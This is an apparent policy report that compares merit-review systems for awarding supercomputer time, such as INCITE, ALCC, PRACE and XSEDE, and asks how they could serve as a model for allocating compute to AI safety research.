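# Merit review of supercomputer time as a model for allocating AI safety compute

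## How public supercomputer time is awarded

Governments share out time on their largest research computers through merit review. Scientists write proposals, experts judge them against published criteria, and the winners receive hours on the machine. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and its computing centres have worked this way since the mid-1980s, most recently through XSEDE and then ACCESS. The US Department of Energy runs a programme called INCITE, and Europe has had PRACE and then EuroHPC.

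Governments now use similar methods to award computing time for AI research. Some researchers want part of that time to go to AI safety research, which aims to find, understand or prevent harmful behaviour by AI systems or misuse of them. Whether the older programmes are a good model for this depends a good deal on how they work.

### What an allocation is

An allocation is a right to use a set amount of time on a shared computer within a fixed period, usually without any funding. In the *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call from UKRI, the main British public research funder, applicants can request between 50,000 and 1,400,000 GPU hours on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, to use within six or twelve months. The call provides no funding.

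A grant provides money for salaries and equipment, and the holder has some freedom in how to spend it. An allocation provides computer time but no money, so a research group often needs both and may have to win them from two separate bodies. Some programmes also provide other non-cash support. INCITE (2024) describes its awards as compute time together with supporting resources and data storage.

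The computing centres could sell the time instead, and they know roughly what it costs. In its manual of allocation procedures, XSEDE (2019) calculated a cost in dollars per hour by adding the cost of buying a machine to the cost of running it over its life, then dividing by the hours it expected to award. It used the figure to show researchers how large their requests were. In *The results of HPCWorld*, White (2012) valued the time awarded by the big programmes at the equivalent of billions of dollars or euros.

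Supercomputer hours are probably not sold because an auction would send them to the groups with the most money, while governments buy these machines to produce science. XSEDE's stated aim was to use the machines efficiently for the best science outcomes, and expert reviewers try to estimate those outcomes directly. The programmes themselves justify review more by custom than by argument. White justified peer review by its wide use among funding agencies, research facilities and scientific publications, and Hart and Hackworth (2019), in *XRAC Reviewer Manual*, traced some of the NSF practices back almost three decades.

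Payment still plays a small role in access. On XSEDE's machines, users could move to a faster queue by giving up extra hours from their allocation. *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (2026) lists four routes on to Snellius, the Dutch national supercomputer: applications for a grant of time, contracts with institutions, European programmes and co-investment in the machine.

### Node-hours, core-hours and GPU-hours

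A supercomputer consists of many servers, called nodes, joined by a fast network. Each node contains conventional processors with many cores each, and may also contain graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. A node-hour is one hour's use of one node, and core-hours and GPU-hours are defined the same way.

A team that wants 500 nodes for 10 days must request 500 × 24 × 10 = 120,000 node-hours. If each node has 64 cores and four GPUs, that is 7.68 million core-hours, or 480,000 GPU-hours. ExecutiveGov's *DOE INCITE Program Opens 2026 Call for Proposals for Advanced Computing Access* puts an INCITE award on Aurora, one of the Department of Energy's largest machines, at 500,000 to 1,000,000 node-hours. UKRI's upper limit of 1.4 million GPU-hours is enough to run about 160 GPUs continuously for a year.

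Hours on different machines are not equivalent, because a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one. XSEDE converted between them by giving each machine a weighting factor, normally its speed on LINPACK (a standard set of linear-algebra programs) relative to one processor of a 1980s Cray. A core-hour on the machine Comet had a factor of 133 and a node-hour on the machine Stampede2 had a factor of 3,101, so 100,000 core-hours on Comet became about 4,290 node-hours on Stampede2. This method works less well for software that does not behave like LINPACK, and XSEDE let users substitute timings of their own programs.

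Awards are hardest to move between machines with different kinds of chip. When XSEDE moved awards from crowded machines to emptier ones, its staff assumed that GPU work could go to other GPU machines but not easily to conventional ones. Spare core-hours on conventional machines are therefore of little use to an AI researcher who needs GPUs.

### The life cycle of an award

Between 2009 and 2011, the people who ran the large programmes compared their methods in a project named HPCWorld. Its aim, according to the European Commission's research project database, CORDIS, was a standard set of criteria and procedures, with PRACE as the model. The project was small, with a budget of €499,960, about half of it from the Commission, according to its fact sheet. The Italian centre CINECA led it with partners in Spain, Germany and France. The working group included White, who managed INCITE, and staff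 from NASA and several US centres that took part in XSEDE. XSEDE later matched its procedures, step by step, to the outline in the project's handbook. White described that outline as idealised and said each institution would have to adapt it.

Before anyone applies, a funder sets the goals, managers write the rules and recruit reviewers, and the programme publishes a call with a deadline. In 2012, INCITE accepted proposals from 11 April to 27 June for computer time in calendar year 2013.

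Applicants then have to justify both the science and the computing time they request. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, INCITE asked applicants what advances would justify such a large award and how their work compared with competing work in their field. They also had to describe their staff, including people they had yet to hire, and their plans for managing time and personnel.

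The next step in the HPCWorld outline is the technical assessment. Experts, usually from the computing centre, check whether the project needs this machine, whether the hardware and software suit it, whether the work plan fits the period, and whether the team has the experience to finish. They answer yes or no and do not judge the worth of the research. In 2016, PRACE graded projects at this stage as strongly recommended, recommended or proposed for rejection.

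Panels from the relevant fields then carry out the scientific review. They look at the project's objective, its relevance and likely impact in its field, and the team's record. PRACE's reviewers wrote comments and gave a score from 1 to 6.

After review, a programme must combine the separate judgements into one ranking and divide the hours. PRACE did this at a meeting of committee members, technical experts, independent panellists and staff. The task is difficult when the requested or recommended time exceeds the time available, which is called oversubscription. XSEDE told its reviewers to judge each request on its merits and ignore the total. Its staff then cut the recommended awards to fit the available time, a step called reconciliation, so a team could receive less time than recommended even if it had persuaded every reviewer. A sample award letter in XSEDE's manual describes a round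 in which applicants requested more than three times the hours available.

The shortage of hours also limits appeals. White raised the problem of where the time for a successful appeal would come from. XSEDE allowed four weeks for appeals but did not accept them against outright rejection, and after most meetings it had no hours left. The PRACE guide for applicants describes a right to reply during the review, before the hours are divided. This seems better because a good reply can still change the result.

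Once an award begins, programmes ask recipients to report how they use their hours. In 2013 the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) required quarterly reports and a closeout report on its one-year awards, according to its *Project Allocation Requests*. PRACE asked for a final report and an acknowledgement in publications.

### The HPCWorld principles and their difficulties

White listed ten principles. Several are ordinary good administration: an open process, confidentiality for proposers and reviewers, prompt notice of results, a right of appeal. Others say more about what kind of competition this is:

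- Reviewers should be experts with knowledge and experience of the subject.
- Nobody should review a proposal in which they have a conflict of interest, whether personal, professional or intellectual.
- All proposals should face a single assessment against the same criteria, and managers should rank them by the criteria in the call.
- Managers should favour no scientific discipline, and should have every proposal judged on scientific excellence.
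- Managers should favour no region, institution or country.

The rule about disciplines matters most for AI safety, because a programme that follows it strictly cannot reserve hours for a subject on the grounds that a government considers it important. The rule about ranking is looser, since whoever writes the call also chooses the criteria. A government can therefore write its priority into the call and still have every applicant judged alike, but writing it in already favours a subject.

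HPCWorld's members also worried that their principles could lead to double jeopardy, in which a team wins a grant from one panel and then has to defend the same research before another to get computing time. If the two panels judge independently and a sound project has a 60 percent chance with each, it has only a 36 percent chance of getting both the money and the hours. To avoid this, XSEDE told reviewers to accept the scientific merit of any request that already had a merit-reviewed grant behind it, and to examine only the computing. This saves effort, but it lets the first panel's mistakes and preferences also affect who gets computing time.

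European programmes also faced the demand that each country get back a fair share of what it pays in, which White listed under its French name, *juste retour*. Review by excellence alone does not produce that. A UK government paper urged full British partnership in PRACE by mid-2013. It called the country's existing position unsustainable because British researchers were winning a disproportionate share of the time compared with the British contribution. This was politically awkward even though the reviewers had followed the principles.

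White's list of practical concerns also includes access for industry, competing proposals on the same topic, the quality of the reviewer pool, and applicants who submit to several centres at once. She offered no solutions to these.

### Three questions in every competition

A programme has to answer three separate questions: whether the science is good, whether the team can use the machine, and whether the work serves a mission that the government or funder has chosen.

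A project can meet any two of the three criteria (scientific merit, computing and national priorities) and fail the third. A brilliant study may not need a national machine because it runs well on a departmental server. A well-prepared team with excellent physics may have nothing to offer a funder who wants new batteries. Different people are also qualified to judge each criterion. Specialists in the field can assess the science and the centre's engineers can assess the computing, but neither group has particular authority to decide what a country should want from its computers.

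HPCWorld kept the scientific and technical questions firmly apart. It covered mission much less, and White's account mentions it mainly as "programme goals" during ranking. But mission can affect awards at almost any point, through the subjects a call invites, the marks reviewers give, or the time managers reserve for a particular purpose.

More recent calls include mission fit as an explicit criterion. For one round on Isambard-AI, the UK government asked a panel of AI researchers to consider whether a project fitted a named priority area, whether it was ambitious or impossible without the machine, and whether the applicants had used GPUs before. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that runs a private cluster, is stricter. According to its *New Project Approval Form*, grantees may use the cluster only for approved projects on machine-learning safety, and work that chiefly makes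 AI systems more capable is out of scope however good it is.

### What AI safety research would use the time for

Much AI safety research involves running models that others have trained. To evaluate a model, researchers give it many tasks and record what it does, often while trying to provoke harmful behaviour. To study its internals, they need its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and they record the calculations inside it as it produces an answer. Other researchers train altered models, such as one with a deliberate fault, to see whether a test finds the fault or further training removes it. The NAIRR Pilot, a US programme that gives researchers access to AI computing, included testing and evaluation, interpretability, resistance to adversarial attacks and assurance of safety guarantees among the aims of its first call. Costs vary enormously. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained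 Models*, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane estimated in 2022 that a paper on anti-Muslim bias in the language model GPT-3 had needed less than $100 of compute, while training Google's PaLM model had cost between $9 million and $17 million. The $100 figure is now out of date, and it never applied to work that trains models.

The argument for public compute starts from academics' limited access to chips. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85 percent had no cloud budget. Companies have far more hardware, but Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that their safety research competes for it with customers and the development of stronger models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends that public schemes support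 work industry is likely to neglect, and lists AI safety first. The need is less certain than these papers suggest. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites evidence that most academic researchers do not consider compute their main constraint, as well as studies in which lack of compute keeps them out of frontier research. A brief search found no proposal that uses the record of the supercomputing programmes to argue for AI safety compute. Heim and Anderljung (2022) come nearest in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. They wanted the planned US resource to judge applications on scientific merit, practicability and responsible practice, with stricter review for larger awards and spot checks on how researchers use the time. Their proposal is close to merit review with a safety condition, but it cites none of the older programmes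 and does not call for reserving a share for safety research.

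## INCITE and the Department of Energy's largest computers

INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) is the main way for scientists to get time on the US Department of Energy's most powerful computers for open research. OLCF's *INCITE 2027 call for proposals* (2026) offers up to 60 percent of the available node-hours on Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. A separate departmental programme, ALCC, awards 30 percent of the time, and the directors of the two computing centres award the remaining 10 percent.

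INCITE made its first awards in 2004, when three projects shared five million core-hours. For 2016, 56 projects shared 5.8 billion core-hours, according to Oak Ridge Today's *INCITE grants awarded to 56 research projects at ORNL, Argonne* (2015). Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*, cite the Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act of 2004 for the rule that access must be competitive and merit-reviewed. Giving INCITE hours to AI safety researchers without a competition would therefore probably create a legal problem. Criteria that favoured AI safety would be easier to defend, because applicants would still compete on merit.

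### What applicants submit

INCITE holds one competition a year. For 2027, it accepted new proposals from 8 April to 15 June 2026 and plans to announce the awards in November. Berrill and colleagues give 1 February 2027 as the start date, so a successful team waits about seven and a half months after the deadline before it can start computing.

Researchers can apply to INCITE from any country and with funding from any source. In the 2026 round, teams led from Australia, France, Israel, Spain and the UK won time. INCITE's panels review the science even when another funder has already approved it, which is the double jeopardy that worried HPCWorld's members.

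The core of a proposal is a narrative of up to 15 pages. It covers the scientific problem, the method, the team and why the work cannot run on a smaller machine. Berrill and colleagues tell applicants that the account of the project's impact matters most.

Applicants must also include a table of milestones that lists the node-hours, run sizes, software and storage needed for each intended result. INCITE does not review proposals without this table.

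In the technical part of a proposal, applicants have to show that their software runs well on many nodes at once. Suppose a simulation takes 10 hours on 100 nodes, or 1,000 node-hours. If it takes 5 hours on 200 nodes, it still uses 1,000 node-hours and the team gets its answer sooner. If it takes 8 hours on 200 nodes, it uses 1,600 node-hours, and much of the extra computing time is wasted. Teams that train AI models can instead report how many samples they process per second as they add nodes. The measurements must come from GPUs, ideally on the machine the team wants, and applicants can ask a centre's director for a small award of computer time to make them.

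INCITE discourages what it calls umbrella proposals, which gather separate projects on one theme without showing how they depend on each other. It prefers proposals in which a research community has agreed on a common plan. An AI safety institute therefore could not easily win a block of INCITE time and share it among many unrelated small projects.

### Peer review and technical assessment

INCITE's manager convenes panels of experts organized by discipline. Each proposal goes to one primary and two secondary reviewers, and the panel then meets to discuss every proposal and decide the ratings and rankings. Reviewers do not join the discussion of any proposal in which they have a conflict of interest.

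INCITE's 2026 round had 109 reviewers. According to INCITE's policies, at least half of its panellists are fellows of learned societies or laboratories, heads of department, or senior managers at other research facilities. Usually, 10 to 15 percent work outside the United States. A separate Data and AI panel may also assess a proposal where appropriate, and would probably assess one on AI safety.

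INCITE publishes the questions that reviewers answer. To assess merit, reviewers explain what important problem the project addresses, how likely it is to produce a high-impact advance, how it compares with other research in the field, and what broader impact it might have. For a company's proposal, broader impact can include economic or strategic benefits to the business. Reviewers also judge whether the project's methods of analysis should lead to valid conclusions and whether its milestones are clear. They assess the team's qualifications and check whether all its members are already in place. They also consider whether the project needs a machine of this size and whether the applicants' estimate of computing hours is reasonable.

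Reviewers then give an overall rating of excellent, very good, good or poor. An excellent project answers a high-impact question or opens a new area of research, and its team consists of the top experts in the field. A good project has moderate impact, and a poor one has minimal or incremental impact. The requirement for top experts is easier to apply in nuclear physics than in a young field such as AI safety, where reviewers may disagree about who the top experts are.

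None of the questions on the list concerns government priorities. Reviewers may mention a project's value to the country under broader impact, but they are not required to, and INCITE gives no guidance on how much it should count.

Meanwhile, computing specialists, including at least one from each centre, carry out the technical assessment. They study the performance data to decide whether the software is efficient and will work at the proposed scale, and they can ask the applicants questions.

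INCITE first ranks proposals by the panels' judgement of their impact, then uses the technical assessment to decide whether the top-ranked projects are ready. It sets no percentages for combining the two reviews, and a project cannot win an award on readiness alone. If project A scored 9 out of 10 for impact and 4 for readiness, while project B scored 6 and 10, a programme that weighted the scores equally would prefer B, by 8 points to 6.5. INCITE would consider A first because of its higher impact. If A's team was not ready, INCITE might offer it a small preliminary award to prepare for a later round.

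This arrangement protects important research from losing computer time to research that is merely well prepared. It also makes awards depend heavily on the panels' estimates of impact, which are harder to check than measurements of software.

### How the committee decides

An awards committee makes the selections. Its members are the directors of the two centres, their directors of science, the INCITE manager and other senior managers. They start from the panels' ratings, rankings and reports, then take account of what the programme calls additional considerations. INCITE's policies of December 2024 gave the example of promoting supercomputer use by underrepresented communities. Berrill and colleagues kept the phrase in 2026 but gave no example.

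The committee therefore has some room to depart from the panels' order. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often it does, because applicants receive the written reviews but not the ratings or rankings.

When there is too little computer time for all the top-ranked projects, the committee estimates how many hours each would need to still produce a significant result. This is INCITE's form of reconciliation, and it explains the emphasis on milestones. If a team asks for one million node-hours to reach four equal milestones, the committee can award 750,000 and leave out the last milestone. Managers make these cuts by judgement, so a project with clear stages is easier to support in part than one that produces nothing until the end.

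Applicants can appeal if they believe there was a procedural or clerical error, but INCITE does not reconsider scientific merit. Applicants who win an appeal receive computer time only as it becomes available.

Each winning team gets a staff specialist with a background in its field or a related one. Awards last one to three years. Teams with multiyear awards must apply for renewal each year, and reviewers look mainly at whether they have met their milestones. INCITE has refused some renewals because the project had made too little progress or had changed scope so much that it no longer met the criteria.

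### Approval by the department

Berrill and colleagues also state that all projects require approval from the Department of Energy. They list this condition among the eligibility criteria and again beside the committee's decisions. It does not appear in the descriptions of award decisions in INCITE's December 2024 policies or its call for 2027 proposals.

None of these documents explains who gives the approval, when, or on what grounds. The approval may be a formality, since the machines belong to the department and its Office of Science announces the awards as its own. It could also allow officials to refuse projects that do not suit current policy after the reviewers have finished, so a strategic priority could affect the result without appearing in the published criteria. A power to refuse would still be of limited use for promoting AI safety, because officials could not use it to add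 safety projects that the committee had not selected.

### The 2026 round

INCITE (2025) reported 143 proposals for 2026, requesting more than 141 million node-hours in total. It awarded 60 percent of the available time on its machines to 75 projects. OLCF also reported 75 projects, and INCITE's file of project fact sheets describes 75, of which 56 are new and 19 are renewals. The file's contents list is numbered up to 77, but three of its entries have no matching description.

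INCITE received 97 proposals in its 2023 round and awarded time to 56 projects (Newswise, *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 56 projects*). The number of winning projects rose to 75 in 2024 (HPCwire, *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*) and 81 in 2025 (Argonne National Laboratory, *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 81 high-impact projects*).

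Berrill and colleagues give the 2026 figures for each machine, including Polaris, a smaller Argonne system that INCITE has dropped for 2027. Some projects won time on more than one machine.

| Machine | Node-hours requested | Node-hours awarded | Requested ÷ awarded | Projects | Median award (node-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 82 million | 37 million | 2.2 | 50 | 700,000 |
| Aurora | 53 million | 29.3 million | 1.8 | 37 | 780,000 |
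| Polaris | 6.9 million | 2.45 million | 2.8 | 15 | 150,000 |

Frontier has 9,856 nodes, so its median award equals about three days of the whole machine. Each node has four GPUs, which makes the award 2.8 million GPU-hours. That is twice the maximum in UKRI's call for Isambard-AI, though the two machines use different GPUs.

In 2026, 46 percent of new proposals succeeded, as did 19 of the 20 applications for renewal. According to INCITE's policies, only a quarter to a third of new proposals have historically succeeded.

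The panels considered 88 percent of all proposals meritorious. Berrill and colleagues count 142 proposals, one fewer than the announcement, so about 125 met that standard. Only 75 won time. Lack of hours therefore ruled out about 50 proposals that reviewers thought deserved support, roughly three times the 17 or so that they judged to lack merit.

A government could steer computer time by subject, choosing among the 125 meritorious proposals without supporting any that reviewers had judged unworthy. Some lower-ranked projects would then replace higher-ranked ones, and the loss in quality would depend on how well the panels can tell a very good proposal from a merely good one.

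### Time reserved for early-career researchers

Since 2022, INCITE has reserved 10 percent of its allocatable time for researchers who earned their doctorate within the past ten years and have never led an INCITE project. Their proposals go through the same peer review and technical assessment as all the others, and the managers then consider the meritorious ones separately.

Berrill and colleagues say that panellists should judge proposals only on merit and not try to promote early-career applicants. Managers apply the reserve afterwards, when they divide the hours.

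In the 2026 round, 37 early-career researchers applied, and the panels put 33 of them in the high or middle range of merit. Thirteen won awards according to Berrill and colleagues, or 14 according to the announcement. They received 19 percent of the awarded time on Frontier and 13 percent on Aurora, and 16 percent of INCITE's time overall.

The early-career share was well above the promised 10 percent. The reserve may have helped some applicants who would otherwise have narrowly missed out, but most of the 13 might have won anyway. Even with the reserve, about 35 percent of early-career applicants succeeded, compared with 46 percent of all new proposals.

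A reserve for AI safety could work in the same way. Reviewers would judge all proposals together, and managers would then set aside some hours for the safety projects that had met the standard. Deciding who qualified would take more judgement than checking the date of a doctorate, because it would require a definition of AI safety research, which applicants would have a reason to stretch. The reserve would also need enough good proposals to be useful. INCITE had 33 meritorious early-career proposals to choose from.

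### Large awards and small requests

For 2027, INCITE expects to make awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on each machine, a wider range than ExecutiveGov reported for Aurora. Teams that want more must explain the need in detail and discuss it with the programme. Berrill and colleagues estimate that an average award is worth several million dollars.

INCITE suggests ALCC or discretionary time to teams that ask for less than 20 percent of the average award on a machine and do not make a strong case for needing that machine. The average award on Frontier in 2026 was about 740,000 node-hours, calculated as the total divided by the number of projects, or 827,000 according to Berrill and colleagues. The threshold is therefore around 150,000 to 165,000 node-hours, or 600,000 to 660,000 GPU-hours. Much of the range in UKRI's call would fall below it.

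INCITE applies this rule flexibly. A project on catalysts at the University of California, Los Angeles, won 150,000 node-hours on Aurora for 2026 and no time on the other machines, although the average Aurora award was at least five times as large.

INCITE also considers how a project uses its hours. It may accept a project made up of many independent jobs if a smaller computer would take unacceptably long to run them and the team has software to manage them. It will probably refuse if a smaller computer could run them in a reasonable time. This makes it harder for safety evaluations to qualify, because they often consist of thousands of independent tests, and a large number of tests is not enough to justify using Frontier. Training a large model across thousands of GPUs fits the rule much better.

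### Confidential work and barred data

Companies can use INCITE time for proprietary work, whose data or results they want to keep private. They face the same peer review as other applicants but pay the full cost of the computing. They must contact the INCITE manager before the call for proposals closes and leave proprietary information out of the proposal.

Using confidential software or input data does not by itself make a project proprietary. Under the wording of the rule, AI safety researchers studying a company's unpublished model could apparently load its confidential weights onto the machine without paying, as long as they did not designate the data or results as proprietary.

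The company would still have to trust the centre's security. INCITE describes its protections as a moderate baseline under US government standards, with additional controls, and warns that the centres cannot guarantee zero risk. Applicants must declare sensitive material and agree suitable protection with the centre. If they need more protection than the centre normally offers, their funder may have to provide it.

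According to Berrill and colleagues, information barred from the machines includes personally identifiable information, classified information, certain nuclear information, and information about the development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The ban on weapons information rules out at least some research on dangerous capabilities. For example, a team testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might need test questions and answers that the centres cannot hold. The ban would not usually affect research on deception or on the internal workings of a model.

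INCITE may be more flexible about personal data. One project from the 2026 round, led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, trains language models on the health records of millions of US veterans. Its public summary does not cover how the team meets the rule on personal information. INCITE invites applicants to discuss special security requirements, so a team with a strong case may be able to arrange an exception or remove identifying details first.

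### AI safety among the 2026 awards

None of the 75 projects described in INCITE's 2026 fact sheets is mainly about the safety or reliability of AI systems. Three other listed projects have no description. One of them belongs to William Collins of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose project in the November announcement uses machine learning to study extreme weather.

AI is nevertheless prominent in the round. At least nine projects aim to build large language models or foundation models, which are large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks. Their subjects include drugs, materials, plant biology, genomes and turbulence. Together they received 6.35 million node-hours on Aurora, more than a fifth of what INCITE awarded there. Many other projects use machine learning to speed up conventional simulations.

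AuroraGPT, an Argonne project to build language models for science, has 3 million node-hours on Aurora, the largest award on any single machine. The team plans models with 8 billion to more than 400 billion parameters. It intends to use reinforcement learning to produce "aligned chat-based interfaces", so the work overlaps with one part of AI safety. But alignment here is a step in making the models useful to scientists, and the summary does not mention tests for harmful behaviour. The Center for AI Safety's rule against capabilities work would probably exclude most of this project from the center's cluster.

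The project on veterans' health records comes closer. The team wants a 100-billion-parameter model that can read much longer medical histories than its earlier models could, to identify patients at risk of suicide and to predict frailty. It also plans to develop ways to explain the model's behaviour to doctors. A mistaken prediction could harm a patient, so this work bears directly on the reliability of an AI system, but it is one part of a medical project.

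Other summaries use terms that have a different meaning in AI safety. An Oak Ridge team is building a "trustworthy" foundation model of turbulence. The summary emphasises that existing models often fail on unfamiliar cases, so "trustworthy" seems to refer mainly to accurate physics. Another Oak Ridge project is titled "Mechanistic Large Language Model for Biological Network Reasoning". In AI safety, mechanistic research usually means studying the calculations inside a model, but the mechanisms in this project are those of genes and proteins.

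Some teams also build safeguards against AI errors into their methods. A team led from the Australian National University uses neural networks to estimate the forces between atoms in possible cancer drugs. When an estimate is too uncertain, the software switches to a slower and more accurate calculation. This makes one scientific tool more reliable, but the project's subject is drug discovery.

INCITE's rules do not exclude AI safety. The programme welcomes AI research, and Berrill and colleagues list both computer science and "Data and AI" among its topics. But INCITE's call for proposals encourages AI projects focused on breakthroughs in science and engineering, which describes a model that designs proteins better than a study of how models deceive their users. A safety team could still argue that its work was a high-impact advance in computer science.

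INCITE publishes fact sheets only for winning projects, so it is unclear whether safety researchers applied and lost or never applied. The minimum scale may have deterred some from applying. The absence of safety projects therefore does not show that reviewers are hostile to them.

The machines suit at least some AI safety research. The Oak Ridge team studying genes and proteins has 750,000 node-hours on Frontier to retrain Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta has published. Safety researchers who wanted to alter and test a model of that size would need much the same access to weights and many of the same computing skills.

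## Computing time for government missions

The Department of Energy's office for Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR) manages a second programme on the same computers as INCITE, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC). Unlike INCITE's reviewers, ALCC's reviewers have to consider what the government wants. The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium of 2020 accepted only research on the pandemic. In both cases, officials set the mission before reviewers read any proposals.

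### From an official's reserve to a competition

ALCC dates from 2009. *ASCR Facility Allocation Policy* (Helland, 2009) described the system it replaced. The director of the department's Office of Science had a reserve of up to 10 percent of the hours at the main computing centres, while INCITE awarded 80 percent of the hours at Argonne and Oak Ridge. A committee that had reviewed INCITE recommended choosing the department's own projects separately, through a similar competition. It wanted these projects to get a significant portion of INCITE's time, but less than half.

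The department abolished the director's reserve and let ALCC award between 5 and 30 percent of the hours. INCITE's share could now fall as low as 60 percent. The department gained more time for its own priorities, but a single official could no longer decide who received it. Supporters of a share for AI safety might also benefit from having it awarded by competition, because scientists who lose hours are more likely to accept a competition than a director's choice.

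ALCC was also meant for national needs. Helland gave the example of the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had received time to calculate storm surges after Hurricane Katrina. At first, teams could apply at any time of year. ALCC now has one deadline a year, which is awkward for emergencies, although responding to them is still one of its stated purposes.

### Who sets the priorities

According to the DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals*, ALCC currently aims to support high-risk, high-payoff research related to the department's mission, respond to national emergencies, and bring new groups of researchers to the largest computers.

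Applicants identify the part of the department that their work would serve, rather than choosing from a short list of subjects. The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ* lists ten research priority areas, each an office or agency within the department. They include fusion, nuclear physics, biological and environmental research, fossil energy, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after nuclear weapons. The FAQ also describes ALCC as focused on "administration priorities", so the White House, as well as the department's own managers, can influence the programme.

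These priorities leave room for much basic science. The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Factsheets 2025* (2025) lists a project that won 2 million node-hours on each of Frontier and Aurora to study the magnetic properties of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. The work has no obvious use in energy or defence, but the department pays for particle physics and counts scientific discovery as part of its mission.

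The need for a sponsor restricts applicants more than the choice of subject does. ALCC provides no money, so applicants must already have funding for the whole award period. That funding can come from outside the department, but applicants must still name a programme manager or sponsor, and the DOE Office of Science warns that projects without input from the sponsoring programme "will not be competitive".

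An AI safety group with a philanthropic grant could therefore apply, but it would probably need a supporter inside the department who wanted the work done. That supporter would most likely be in ASCR. The DOE Office of Science's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists methods for "building and understanding" foundation models among ASCR's plans for 2027, and research on the internal workings of AI systems could fit that description. It would be harder to find a supporter for a study of whether chatbots deceive their users.

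### How ALCC scores mission relevance

The application resembles INCITE's. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*, teams submit a narrative of up to 15 pages, a table of milestones and a plan for managing staff. For the year beginning in July 2026, proposals were due on 26 January and the department promised decisions by 29 May. A successful team could start about five months after the deadline, sooner than under INCITE.

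Outside scientists, computing specialists and programme managers from the department review each proposal. Under the DOE Office of Science's *2020 ALCC Review Questions* (2020), reviewers first explain how the project supports the department's mission, then assess its scientific merit, its need for a large computer, its methods, its team and the size of the request. They then give the whole proposal one score from 1 to 6.

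The form assigns no points to mission relevance and has no formula for weighing it against merit. Reviewers are told to use all their answers when choosing a score, but the score definitions cover only the importance of the scientific question, the quality of the method and the knowledge of the team. A reviewer could reasonably give a 5 to an excellent project with a weak connection to the department's work.

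The department's mission probably has more influence before and after the scoring than during it. Staff can reject a proposal unrelated to that mission without sending it to reviewers. After the reviews, an internal working group selects the winners. Its members are the ALCC programme manager, programme managers from across the department and the leaders of ASCR. They base their choices on the reviewers' comments and on what the DOE Office of Science calls "agency/office priorities".

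People who work for the offices that ALCC is meant to serve therefore make the final choice. Unlike INCITE's panels of scientists, they have the authority to decide what the department needs. They can also favour their own offices, and the published rules do not limit how far they can depart from the scores. ALCC is more open than INCITE in that applicants can ask for their scores as well as the anonymous comments.

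| | INCITE | ALCC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Frontier and Aurora | Up to 60 percent | 10 to 30 percent |
| Government mission | Not among the reviewers' questions | First of the reviewers' questions in 2020, and a factor in selection |
| Scientific merit | Panels rate and rank proposals | Reviewers give one score that also covers mission |
| Evidence that software runs well on many nodes | Expected | Optional |
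| Funding | Source does not count | Must be in place, with input from a sponsor in the department |
| Who selects | Directors and senior managers of the centres | Programme managers and ASCR leaders |

AI safety researchers would benefit from the evidence about software being optional, because their evaluations often consist of many separate tests. They would still have to use the GPUs on machines that have them and explain why they need a machine of this class.

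### Hours, demand and unused time

For 2026–27, the DOE Office of Science estimated that ALCC would have 20 million node-hours on Frontier and 16 million on Aurora, a little over half of what INCITE awarded on each machine for 2026. It also offered 1 million on Polaris and 3.5 million on Perlmutter, a computer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that is not part of INCITE.

In the previous round, 56 projects shared just over 38 million node-hours, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Department of Energy Awards 38 Million Node-Hours of Computing Time* (2025). The average award was about 680,000 node-hours, although nodes on different machines are not equivalent. The muon project received more than a tenth of the total. ALCF, Argonne's computing centre, listed 25 of the 56 projects as users of its machines.

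Applicants for that round requested five times as much computing time as was available, according to the DOE Office of Science, compared with three times for INCITE's 2025 round. Limiting ALCC to the department's mission has not left it short of applicants. This is weak evidence that a programme limited to AI safety would attract enough of them, because the department has paid for research in physics, chemistry and energy for decades, and the scientists it supports already know how to use large computers. A programme for a younger field might get far fewer good proposals.

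ALCC has also started to take back hours that teams do not use and give them to other projects. Under the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, a project that has used less than 10 percent of its award by 1 November 2026, four months into the allocation year, loses a quarter of the remainder. A project that has used between 10 and 25 percent loses 15 percent of the remainder. For example, a team that won 1 million node-hours and used only 50,000 would lose 237,500. There is a second check on 1 March.

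This is sensible on a machine in such high demand, but it suits teams that work at a steady pace. Safety researchers saving their hours to test a new model could lose many of them if the model came out late.

### Directors' discretionary time

The centres' directors can award 10 percent of computing time outside both competitions. Judging by the size of INCITE's share, this comes to about 6 million node-hours a year on Frontier, or some 25 million GPU-hours, which is more than 15 times the largest award UKRI offered on Isambard-AI.

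Teams can apply at any time, and proposals are judged mainly on strategic impact and feasibility. Most awards are small. Researchers use them to move software to a new machine, improve it and measure how well it runs, often in preparation for a larger proposal. INCITE advises applicants who need such measurements to request discretionary time at least two months before INCITE's deadline.

At Oak Ridge, reviewers using the OLCF's *Director's Discretionary (DD) Allocation Review Form* (2010) first assigned each project to one of four types. Three were mainly technical: preparing for a large project, improving software, or making measurements for INCITE, which could take as little as one month. The fourth, strategic partnerships, was for work that matched the plans of the department or the laboratory. Its listed interests included bioenergy, energy storage and climate.

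Reviewers then marked the project as ready or not ready and judged whether the request was reasonable. They scored scientific merit from 1 to 5, but only if they felt qualified. This was still merit review, but much lighter than a meeting of specialist panels.

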